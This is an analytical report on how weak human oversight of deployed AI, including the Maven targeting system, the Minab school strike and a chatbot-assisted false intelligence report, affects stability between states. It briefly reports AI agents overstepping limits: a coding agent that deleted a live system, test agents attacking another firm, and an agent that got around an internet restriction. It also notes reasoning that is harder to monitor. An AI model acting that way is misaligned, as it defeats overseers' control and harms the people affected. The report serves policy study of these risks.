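# How gaps in human oversight of deployed AI affect strategic stability between states

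## What do human oversight and strategic stability mean?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is people's ability to follow, judge, correct and stop what an AI system does, either while it works or afterwards. Strategic stability is a condition between rival states, especially nuclear-armed ones, in which neither has a strong incentive to strike first or is likely to escalate by mistake. The two are connected because stability depends on leaders knowing what their own forces are doing and correctly judging what the other side's forces are doing, and software now shapes both kinds of knowledge. An oversight gap exists when deployed AI systems need more oversight than people and institutions can supply. Such gaps may or may not make crises and wars more likely.

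### Oversight and control

Laws and technical standards use "oversight" and "control" loosely, often as synonyms. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) reviewed how writers on management and on AI use the words, and proposed a distinction. Control is operational and happens before or while a system runs. It aims to prevent failures, for example through a programmed limit on what the software may do or an operator with a stop button. Oversight happens afterwards, or at the level of policy and management. Examples include audits, accident reports and legal liability, which reveal failures and give people reasons to avoid future ones. Manheim and Homewood call the two together "supervision".

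What most people call human oversight is closer to the broad meaning, which covers both control and after-the-fact review, and that meaning suits relations between states. A government affected by a malfunction has little reason to care whether a programmed limit or an audit failed. The distinction between control and review still matters because only some harms are reversible. A bank that catches a fraud late can often reverse the payment, so later review is useful there, but no one can reverse a missile strike. Military settings therefore depend mostly on control, and later review helps mainly with the next crisis.

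The distinction between oversight and control also depends on what counts as part of the system. A human inspector at the end of an automated production line oversees the line if the two are treated as separate, but is a control within the system if they are treated as one, even though the work is the same. A government's promise to keep people "in control" of its AI is similarly hard to assess until the government specifies who can stop what, and how fast.

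Live supervision works only if people understand a system well enough to notice a failure and have time to act before it causes harm. A car's fuel injection runs too fast for that, so engineers set its limits in advance, which is possible because the injector operates in a small and fully known range of conditions. Setting such limits is much harder for systems that meet changing situations. For cases where nothing better is available, Manheim and Homewood suggest a crude measure, coverage × detection × remediation. As an invented example, if reviewers look at half of a system's outputs, they might recognise 60 per cent of the errors in them and correct 80 per cent of those in time. If errors are spread evenly, the reviewers correct 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 24 per cent, of all errors, and the other 76 per cent get through.

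### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers usually describe supervision by a person's place in a decision "loop". With a human in the loop, the system waits for a person to choose or approve. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while someone watches and can override it. With the human out of the loop, nobody intervenes after it is activated.

Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) matches the Pentagon's terms with the "loop" terms. A semi-autonomous weapon, roughly the in-the-loop case, engages only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised weapon is the on-the-loop case. An autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without further human action. The last two categories overlap, because the official definition of an autonomous weapon, reproduced in DefenseScoop's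 *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), includes operator-supervised weapons.

The label often depends more on how a weapon is used than on the machine itself. Anduril, an American defence company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop". But the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final call on each engagement, which puts that person in the loop. A change of rules could move the same drone to another category.

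American policy does not require a person in the loop. In 2021 a colonel working on defences against drones said that the Pentagon had no authority to take people out of the loop, but CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* contradicted him. The current policy is set out in a Department of Defense directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). According to the department's summary, its central standard is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". "Appropriate" has no formal definition. In a 2016 statement, American diplomats said this vagueness was deliberate because the right level varies with the setting. In a 2026 memorandum, the White House told the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days.

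Someone whose job is to approve a computed decision may do nothing more than sign it, which Manheim and Homewood call "a veneer of human oversight". Effective review needs a person who can recognise an error, has time to think, and works in an organisation that acts on refusals. Even then, automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence shows it is wrong, can undermine the review.

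The loop picture comes from the American strategist John Boyd's cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. In Boyd's version, almost all the complexity lies in orienting, which means making sense of what one has observed. Manheim and Homewood argue that talk of loops focuses attention on deciding and acting, while most of the known failures concern orienting. This seems right, and it matters a good deal for intelligence and command, because a general can have full authority to fire and still see the battlefield only as software has sorted it.

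### The systems in question

Decision-support systems sort information or recommend actions, while a person formally decides. According to Just Security, the war in Iran shows that AI already automates or advises on steps before and after anyone fires a weapon.

Autonomous weapons have existed since at least the early 1990s, when Israel's Harpy drone could find and attack radar emitters by itself. Ukrainian intelligence has described the V2U, a Russian munition that appeared in February 2025, as autonomous; it can reportedly pick and strike targets with no link to an operator. Investment is rising. On 30 September 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The command is still a concept, as The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous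 Warfare Through Project Agincourt* notes, and officials have until October 2027 to prepare for its creation.

In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system, built to detect missile launches, falsely showed an incoming American attack, and the watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction. That system used no machine learning. A modern replacement might, and its designers would have to train it on simulated data because no large record of real nuclear attacks exists. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, treats the reliance on simulated data as a separate source of error.

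Cyber-defence software watches networks and blocks or isolates apparent intrusions, in some cases without waiting for a person. Commercial AI agents pursue a goal over many steps, using software tools without approval for each step. Private firms build and run them, so a government may know little about what agents on its own territory are doing. Commercial and military uses are hard to separate. In February 2026 the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic fell out partly over the use of Anthropic's model Claude in fully autonomous weapons. Definitions written for weapons fit such software badly. According to Just Security, it is unclear where the Pentagon's categories would place AI agents that plan operations and propose them to commanders.

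### Strategic stability, from narrow to broad

The American economist Thomas Schelling set out the core idea at length in 1960. In a crisis, each side may fear that the other is about to attack. If striking first would destroy much of the enemy's arsenal, that fear becomes a reason to strike, and each side knows the other can reason the same way. Schelling argued that this "reciprocal fear of surprise attack" could break relations that were already badly strained, though he did not claim that most wars start this way. The usual prescription is mutual vulnerability, in which both sides keep the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack (a second-strike capability), so neither gains by striking first.

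Governments took decades to adopt the term jointly. Washington and Moscow first agreed on a use of it in a statement of June 1990, according to PIR Center's *Stability by Any Other Name* (2025), and they still differ over its meaning. Acton, in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability* (2013), passes on three senses that Edward Warner, an American arms-control negotiator, had observed:

- Narrowly, no state has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first (crisis stability) or to build up its nuclear forces (arms race stability).
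- More broadly, nuclear-armed states are not in armed conflict with one another.
- Most broadly, states in a region or in the whole world enjoy peaceful relations.

American officials mostly use "strategic stability" in the narrow sense, while Russian officials switch between the narrow sense and broader ones. Many Chinese writers argue that the concept presupposes a balance of power that China and the United States do not have.

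Acton prefers an even narrower definition. He calls a relationship stable if neither side sees a reason to change its nuclear posture out of fear that the other might use nuclear weapons first in a crisis. The definition excludes nuclear use from any other motive. Its advantage is that it explains crisis instability and arms racing as effects of the same fear over different timescales. Within minutes or days, a frightened state can launch. Within hours or days, it can raise its alert level, as China did in October 1969 when its defence minister feared an imminent Soviet attack. Over months it can move missiles, and over years it can build more of them.

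This definition is probably too narrow for questions about AI. A drone malfunction that started a conventional war nobody chose would not count as instability unless fear of a nuclear first strike played a part. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* uses a looser test: war should occur only if at least one side deliberately chooses it. Human oversight directly affects whether anyone made that choice. Acton himself gives a reason to look beyond arsenals. Cold War analysts built models from the hardness of missile silos and the accuracy of missiles because they could measure them, and left out bad advice, miscalculation, misperception and poor communication. Failures of AI oversight would mostly fall among those omitted factors.

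Governments also do not always want stability. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, an essay on Schelling's legacy, describes how he advised President Kennedy during the Berlin crisis of 1961 to plan nuclear use to raise the shared risk, and how he wrote elsewhere of "the threat that leaves something to chance". A state that bargains this way gains some advantage when its rival doubts that events will stay under control.

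### Four kinds of escalation

*Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 RAND Corporation monograph, defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. Thresholds depend on what participants believe, so one side can cross the other's threshold without knowing it exists.

Escalation is deliberate when a state takes a step it knows is escalatory. Germany, for example, began unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War hoping to strangle the British war economy.

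Inadvertent escalation also starts with an intended act, but the actor does not foresee how the other side will take it. In late 1950, United Nations forces drove into North Korea after American leaders had dismissed the possibility of Chinese intervention, and China entered the war. Historians long assumed that the approach to the Yalu River had provoked China. Later work in Chinese records points to the crossing of the 38th parallel, much further south, which suggests that such thresholds are hard to identify even in hindsight.

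Accidental escalation begins with an event that no responsible leader intended. On 24 August 1940 a small force of German bombers hit London by mistake. British aircraft raided Berlin the following night, which contributed to the German decision to begin the Blitz.

Unauthorised escalation happens when someone under command uses force without orders or against them. Nobody knows who fired the first shot of the American Revolutionary War, at Lexington in April 1775, but neither commander had ordered it. *Dangerous Thresholds* classes unauthorised acts as accidental escalation, since national leaders did not intend them. With AI, it is worth distinguishing unauthorised acts from other accidents, because an act with a target and an apparent purpose can be mistaken for policy, while a navigation error usually cannot.

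The remedies differ and can conflict. Threats may deter deliberate escalation, but they do not stop a state from taking a step it does not see as dangerous. The remedy for that is for other states to explain their thresholds, which they dislike doing because it can mean admitting weakness. Soviet leaders, for example, could hardly have announced that a conventional war in Europe would expose their nuclear forces. Preventing accidents requires reliable equipment, sound procedures and training, but measures to deter an attack can make accidents more likely.

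CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, finds that few wars began without policymakers' authorisation, though it accepts that provocative incidents can escalate crises. That record comes almost entirely from forces in which people decided whether to fire, so it is weaker evidence about forces in which they do not.

### Misperception and the security dilemma

Misperception is a wrong belief about what another state is doing, can do or wants. Late in NATO's 1995 air campaign in Bosnia, planners chose cruise missiles for an air-defence target only because the weapon suited the job. Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw the first use of cruise missiles in that conflict as a major escalation.

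The security dilemma can arise even between states that want only to be safe. One state strengthens its defences, and a rival that cannot be sure the buildup is only defensive strengthens its own. The first state takes this as confirmation of its worries, and both end up less secure. Acton's history of the Cuban missile crisis describes a similar cycle. In early 1962 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev learned that American officials had examined a plan for a nuclear first strike the previous summer. The news appears to have contributed to his decision to send missiles to Cuba, which in turn alarmed Washington.

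### Four proposed routes from weak oversight to instability

Researchers have suggested several ways in which AI could upset strategic stability. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* collects the main ones for nuclear forces and cautions that militaries are at too early a stage of adopting AI there for anyone to test them against experience. Across the wider range of systems described above, the suggestions come down to four routes:

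1. Software misreads sensor data or reports, the people who review its output miss the error, and leaders act deliberately on a false picture.
2. Systems on opposing sides react to one another faster than people can step in, and an exchange grows past the point where leaders would have stopped it.
3. An AI system does harm in another country that no official ordered, and the injured state takes the act for policy.
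4. A state comes to doubt that its forces would survive an attack, or that it could still command them afterwards, and concludes in a crisis that waiting is more dangerous than striking first.

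## How far does oversight trail deployment, and why do states not wait?

All four routes to instability assume an oversight gap, but there is no agreed measure of its size. The available figures measure it only indirectly, through how fast the use of AI has grown, how many people check the results and for how long, and which errors they missed. Most of these figures are American, because the United States discloses more about its military AI than China or Russia does.

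### Deployment by deadline

The Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, set out its AI Acceleration Strategy in a memo of 9 January. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first" and to have the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that Congress has not written into law, and Hegseth wants "blockers" removed in areas including testing and certification. He writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means the match between what a system does and what its users intend.

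Hegseth also ordered regular figures on how quickly flagship projects deploy, how much people use AI systems and how the systems affect missions. Future funding is to depend mainly on usage and mission effect. In the unclassified text he asks for no comparable count of errors found or corrected, so a programme manager can see that fast adoption brings in funding and that the figures will not reflect careful checking. The push for speed predates this administration. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) counts the memo as the third such strategy in four years.

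GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for commercial chatbots, grew from 80,000 users in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026, out of a workforce of about 3.5 million. Those numbers come from Emil Michael, a Pentagon official cited in ChatAI's *The Pentagon Turns to AI to Draft Congressional Reports*, and they do not show how heavily each person uses the tools. Michael also praised AI for drafting a mandatory report to Congress in five hours instead of 200, according to Fortune (2026). Congress supervises the Pentagon partly through such reports, so AI is now helping to write the material that overseers read.

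The Pentagon's staff for promoting careful use of AI has not grown in step with deployment. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) summarizes an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects under way. In 2023, the office that helps teach its responsible AI guidelines had permission to hire ten people. By February 2026 it had filled three of those posts, and the GAO thought it unlikely to fill the rest.

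The GAO also questioned ten officials, each working on a different AI weapon or tool. Six had identified risks in using their system in operations, and four said that their project's requirements did not match the guidelines. Ten answers are too few to estimate a rate for 300 projects, some of the ten projects were at an early stage, and most officials had taken at least first steps towards following the guidelines. Still, three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring their system after deployment.

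Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon plans to name a commander for the planned Autonomous Warfare Command by 7 January 2027. If Congress does not pass the necessary laws in time, the organisers expect Hegseth to delegate his existing powers. The Army wants autonomous artillery and combat vehicles in the field by fiscal year 2028, according to The National Law Review.

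### A thousand targets in a day

Palantir, an American data-analysis company, built the Maven Smart System under a $1.3 billion Pentagon contract. Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals on one screen, classifies possible targets, recommends weapons and drafts strike plans. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), Maven used Anthropic's model Claude to rank targets by importance and draft a legal justification for each strike. A military lawyer who receives a finished argument for a strike has to look for what it leaves out, which is hard when hundreds arrive at once.

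More than 20,000 American military personnel used Maven by mid-2025, according to Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained*, and NATO acquired its own version the same year. Press figures for the time it saves differ. Republic World reports that targeting information that once took 12 hours now takes less than a minute, while NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours* describes a fall from as much as 72 hours to a few hours. The two figures probably measure different parts of the process. The reduction in people may matter more. In exercises, 20 soldiers with Maven did work that had occupied 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Most of those 2,000 were doing routine work, but some would have noticed mistakes.

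The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to a Washington Post report cited by Military Times, and Maven generated hundreds of the coordinates. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said that AI tools had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. He added that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", as Arab News reports, but did not say how long each decision took.

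The best-known figure for how long people spend reviewing AI-selected targets comes from Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine published accounts by unnamed intelligence officers of a system called Lavender, which marked people as suspected members of Hamas and other armed groups. The officers said that about 20 seconds was spent on each name before a strike was approved, mainly to check that the target was a man. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, describes the same reporting, in which personnel served as a "rubber stamp" although the system was wrong as much as 10 per cent of the time. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify terrorists. It said that Lavender is a database for cross-checking intelligence sources and that analysts examine every target independently. Outsiders cannot inspect the records, so the 20-second figure remains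 an allegation.

As an illustration of these differences at the scale of the Iran campaign, suppose that reviewers must check 1,000 targets within a day. At 20 minutes per target, the work takes about 333 hours and requires about 42 people on eight-hour shifts. At 20 seconds per target, one person can finish in under six hours.

A department of about three million people can find 42 reviewers, so a shortage of staff cannot be the main reason for hurried review, if review was hurried. Reviewers also need the right training, clearances and data, and commanders have to accept the delay. Planners prepare many targets before a war begins, so the number of strikes on the first day does not show how long anyone spent on each. A 20-minute review helps only if the reviewer looks at something other than the record that misled the software.

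### What failed at Minab

On that first day, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. UN and Iranian officials put the death toll at 168 or more, including over 100 children under 12. A UN mission later counted 157 dead, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The school stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base and had been inside its perimeter until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016.

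The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, but officials familiar with the findings gave Bloomberg an account, which The New Indian Express retells in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. Satellite images had shown separate entrances, a playground and sports markings for years. An intelligence analyst noticed some of the changes as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. That database still listed the site as a military facility, and Maven used the outdated entry. The officials also blamed compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. By Manheim and Homewood's measure, this was a failure of remediation, since detection had succeeded years before the strike.

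People disagree about how much of the blame belongs to AI. Former military officials told Semafor that humans were at fault because they had fed Maven stale data. Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the school site as a target, and the retired general David Petraeus believes that a person made the final decision. These accounts can all be true. The same bad entry could have led to the same strike without AI, as outdated maps and lists did in earlier wars. Maven probably increased the number of entries that could become strikes in one day, and so reduced the time anyone had to question a particular one.

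The military responded partly with more software. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, tightened its targeting procedures and expanded the use of AI to verify intelligence. Palantir changed Maven to recheck the underlying intelligence before making a recommendation. 72news.ru's *Военные США изменили работу ИИ после удара по школе в Иране*, a Russian summary of Bloomberg's reporting, mentions dozens of adjustments, including new public data on where civilians are. Some officials warn in private that the chance of a repeat is still high. Software is well suited to comparing old records with new images, so these changes may well prevent another Minab. They also leave people dependent on AI to check the recommendation as well as to make it.

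Defenders of such systems often argue that they make strikes more precise, which would make up for thinner review. The public evidence for this is weak. Military Times, citing Defense Department data, reports that Maven identifies objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined early American use of the system in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced harm to civilians, which rose after its introduction. Other things may have changed in Somalia at the same time, so Maven did not necessarily cause the rise.

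### Commercial agents

AI developers face a similar shortfall in overseeing their own agents. No full count of these agents is public, but one investigation gives an idea of the scale. In August 2026, METR, which evaluates AI models, reported on an OpenAI cybersecurity test in which about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and many went on to attack another company. At one item a minute, a person would need about 1,170 hours, or seven months of full-time work, to read them all.

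Developers therefore rely on other software to read what agents write, including the reasoning a model writes before it acts. This check works only while the reasoning remains readable and reflects what the model then does. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model had become harder to monitor.

*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., 2026) says the largest gap is between laboratory testing and daily use. It draws on interviews with 14 practitioners in fields such as AI security and open-source intelligence. Developers test models mostly before release and under controlled conditions. Institutions then run the models alongside old software they were never tested with. The operators do not fully understand the models and are under pressure to produce results. The paper's example is a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, which was given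 a routine bug to fix in December 2025 and deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage. The paper also found that people supervise agents less closely as the agents prove useful, and hand over decisions they never meant to give up. It calls its framework exploratory, and 14 interviews cannot show how common the pattern is.

These commercial weaknesses matter to armies because armies buy the same models. Agent Network, a project in Hegseth's strategy, is to develop agents for tasks "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. The Pentagon's 30-day target for fielding new models leaves it little time to find out how a model behaves on its own networks.

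### Why a state deploys before it is ready

A government could know all of this and still deploy. A simple two-player game shows why. Two rival states each choose either to wait until oversight catches up or to deploy now. The payoffs below are invented, and higher numbers are better. Each cell gives State A's payoff, then State B's.

| | B waits | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
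| A deploys | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B waits, A gets 4 by deploying and 3 by waiting. If B deploys, A gets 2 by deploying and 1 by waiting. Deploying is better for A whatever B does, and B faces the same choice. So both deploy and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had waited. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to wait does not solve it, because a state that believed its rival's promise would gain by breaking its own.

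American officials describe their situation in similar terms. Hegseth writes that military AI will be a race "for the foreseeable future". The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* (2026) finds that his strategy rests on a single premise, that the side that learns and fields AI fastest wins. If that is true, the payoff of 1 for waiting alone represents a serious loss, which no defence minister would want to have to justify.

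The premise leaves out accidents. Suppose a state that deploys alone gets powerful but unreliable forces, and that mistaken strikes, malfunctions and the resulting crises cut its payoff from 4 to 2.5. If B waits, A now gets 3 by waiting and only 2.5 by deploying. Mutual waiting has therefore become an equilibrium, meaning that neither state can do better by changing its choice alone. Mutual deployment is still an equilibrium, because a state whose rival deploys still gets 2 by deploying and 1 by waiting.

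Which of the two outcomes occurs depends on trust. Suppose A thinks B will wait with probability *p*. Waiting is then worth 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, to A, and deploying is worth 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 0.5*p*. Waiting is better only if *p* is above two-thirds. A state that is 60 per cent confident that its rival will wait should therefore still deploy, even though it would prefer that both waited.

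Accidents would presumably also happen if both states deployed. If they cut the payoff for mutual deployment from 2 to 1.5, the confidence a state needs before waiting falls from two-thirds to one half. So the case for waiting depends on how much accidents harm the state that deploys and how likely its rival is to hold back. In his sentence about imperfect alignment, Hegseth in effect estimates that this harm is low.

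He may be right about the harm to the United States, which is the only harm included in its own payoff. The people who died at Minab were Iranian. A similar error against a nuclear-armed rival would do far more harm to the state that made it, and in 2026 a false AI-assisted report nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship. A government that counts only the accidents it has already had will tend to underestimate the harm to itself.

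The game leaves out that states can deploy some systems and hold back others, and that they choose again every year. Each can therefore reward the other's restraint, if it can see it. The game also treats each state as a single decision-maker. Inside the Pentagon, officials who field systems quickly get credit now, while the consequences of an accident may fall on someone else years later. That incentive would push the Pentagon towards deployment even without a rival.

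### Why militaries also want control

The game may well overstate the danger, because commanders have good reason to hold back software that might hit the wrong target or ignore orders. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. Companies like his have repeatedly had to decide how much AI to use, and they soon learn from results at the front when they have chosen badly. This restraint works best for failures that users see at once, and less well for errors like the one at Minab, where the missile apparently went where its operators had sent it.

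The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, also requires senior officials to review certain weapons before development and again before fielding. Breaking Defense reported in 2023 that the deputy secretary can waive most of the process "in cases of urgent military need". The Pentagon at one point indicated that no weapon had yet needed the review, which suggests either that no proposed weapon met the criteria or that those that did received waivers. According to DefenseScoop (2026), the department has since disclosed little about how it applies the directive to specific weapons, so outsiders cannot tell how strict the directive is in practice.

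The directive's future is uncertain. NSPM-11, the White House memorandum signed on 5 June 2026, ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year. One aim is to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. But the update must also ensure that autonomous weapons operate within the chain of command, and commanders stay personally accountable for their legal obligations, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the revision shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement. The deadline for the update passed on 3 September with no public report of a new version, so the January 2023 text appears to remain in force.

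NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a defence official as saying that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The directive does not require this, so the practice could change without a new rule. The Pentagon's rules for software are firmer. Under guidance that took effect on 8 September 2026, developers must treat AI-written code as unverified, and a person must review and approve any AI-generated change to functions that affect safety or security. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes further duties, including keeping a record of which models a team used. The department wants new models within 30 days, yet it has written fairly careful rules for one use of them. Having those rules does not mean it has enough reviewers to follow them.

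### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over who should set the limits. Anthropic's contract terms prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", but Hegseth's January strategy required contracts to allow "any lawful use". According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the court's opinion, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The war with Iran began two days later, with Claude still in use inside Maven. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and the department then ordered its removal within 180 days.

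On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. The majority accepted the Pentagon's fear that Anthropic might alter Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered necessary and authorised. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges did not doubt the company's "noble intentions" but held that its motives were irrelevant. In a separate case in California, a judge had found that the Pentagon acted illegally by punishing Anthropic for its criticism.

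The Pentagon wanted assurance that software in its weapons and planning systems would follow commanders' orders. That is a reasonable demand from a military, and voters can remove a government but not a company's chief executive. Anthropic wanted a limit that would hold even if a commander was willing to exceed it. The ruling lets the Pentagon drop a supplier for insisting on such limits, and NSPM-11 requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policy. The remaining limits on military use are in law and in the government's own directives, including the one it is now rewriting.

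### Company pauses and the White House Accord

Some developers slowed down in 2026, which a strict reading of the prisoner's dilemma would not predict. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company announced on 18 August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. In a post of 31 August, Anthropic described a pause of several weeks in some higher-risk training. OpenAI announced a broader pause in late September, after an agent got around a restriction on internet access. This pause covered training and tool use by OpenAI's most capable models, and the company promised to resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards. Amodei had already publicly called for the industry to slow development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him.

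These pauses followed incidents involving the companies' own agents, and they fit the version of the game in which accidents harm whoever deploys. An AI company whose agents break into another firm must answer to investigators and customers, and possibly to courts. The August pauses were also short, so the companies gave up little even if rivals carried on. The pauses are weaker evidence about states, because an army in a crisis cannot count on its rival to wait two weeks, and much of the harm from its mistakes falls on foreigners.

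President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 in an attempt to make restraint more widespread. According to the Associated Press, the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and Trump promised to appoint someone to oversee the arrangement. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump has called it "morally binding".

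The accord does little to close the oversight gap between states. It concerns how American companies govern themselves, so it does not change the Pentagon's 30-day target or bind any developer in China. It also sets no legal penalty for breaking the promise, so the payoffs in the game stay roughly the same. The external auditors could matter more than the rest of the accord. If they are independent and can publish what they find, rivals at home and abroad would have some evidence that restraint is real, and that evidence could raise *p* in the version of the game with damaging accidents. If the reports stay inside the companies, the Chinese government has no more reason to wait than before.

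## Why do people who approve AI output still miss its errors?

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, American troops came close to boarding a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report that an analyst had prepared using a chatbot. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. It is the clearest public example so far of the first route to instability, in which a state acts deliberately on false information.

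### From a cargo query to a boarding party

The analyst worked at Special Operations Command, which oversees the American military's special forces, and had information about the ship's cargo manifest from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. The analyst gave this information to a chatbot, which wrongly concluded that the cargo included parts for a nuclear weapons programme. With more help from AI, the analyst wrote up this conclusion in the usual format for intelligence reports and circulated it. Schuler (2026) points out in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like ordinary intelligence work.

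The military began preparing to intercept the ship. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the intelligence. They discovered that a chatbot had helped produce it and had misidentified the cargo, and they called off the boarding.

All of this depends on anonymous sources who spoke to one news organisation, CNN. Gulf News' *AI-generated report nearly sparked US military action against China* reports that four sources said the military moved towards an operation, two said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two others said aircraft were already in the air. Many outlets have retold the story, but they relied on CNN and so don't confirm it independently. The Pentagon and the Pacific branch did not answer CNN's questions. Central Command had not replied to the news agency AFP when The Straits Times published *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*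 (2026).

CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the analyst used a commercial or government chatbot. According to TechRadar's *It almost started a war*, it is also unknown what checks the report went through before it circulated and whether the analyst suspected a mistake.

The retellings disagree about whether the chatbot or the analyst gathered the material. Ynetnews describes a chatbot that combined open sources with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other signals) from government databases. In The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, the analyst gave the chatbot that mixture. An analyst who relied on the chatbot to gather the material may never have seen what it left out, while one who chose the material may have introduced some of the error. The Ynetnews version also implies that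 the chatbot had access to classified databases, which would suggest a government system. Such a system would not necessarily have been more reliable, since a former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools are not always fundamentally different from commercial products.

### How close was a war?

One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war". That is a judgement about how China would have responded to a boarding that never happened, and a precedent suggests otherwise. In 1993 the United States wrongly accused a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces shadowed the ship for weeks, until an inspection in a Saudi port found none of the chemicals. China was furious and demanded an apology, but the dispute did not lead to fighting.

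So intelligence agencies can make this kind of mistake without AI, and the resulting dispute can stay diplomatic. However, China had agreed to the inspection of the *Yinhe*. In 2026, armed troops would have boarded during a regional war, perhaps against the crew's resistance. I can't rule out shooting based on these two cases, but a serious diplomatic crisis seems more likely.

China's public reaction was mild. In *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, Feng (2026) quotes Shen Yi, a professor at Fudan University, who warned of the risks of putting speed before verification. The article appeared in Global Times, a state-run newspaper, and is not an official statement. Its mild tone is also weak evidence of how Beijing would have reacted in the spring to news that American troops were on a Chinese ship.

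### The analyst's mistake and the readers' mistake

The analyst may have shown automation bias, which means trusting a machine over contrary evidence. But nobody has said what other evidence the analyst had, so the analyst could also have simply failed to look for any.

The officials who received the report trusted a colleague and a format, as readers of intelligence reports have to do every day because they cannot redo each other's work. As far as anyone has said, they did not know that a chatbot had drawn the conclusion, so automation bias does not really describe their behavior. A raw chatbot answer looks like one, which warns readers, but the analyst removed that warning by putting the answer into the standard format.

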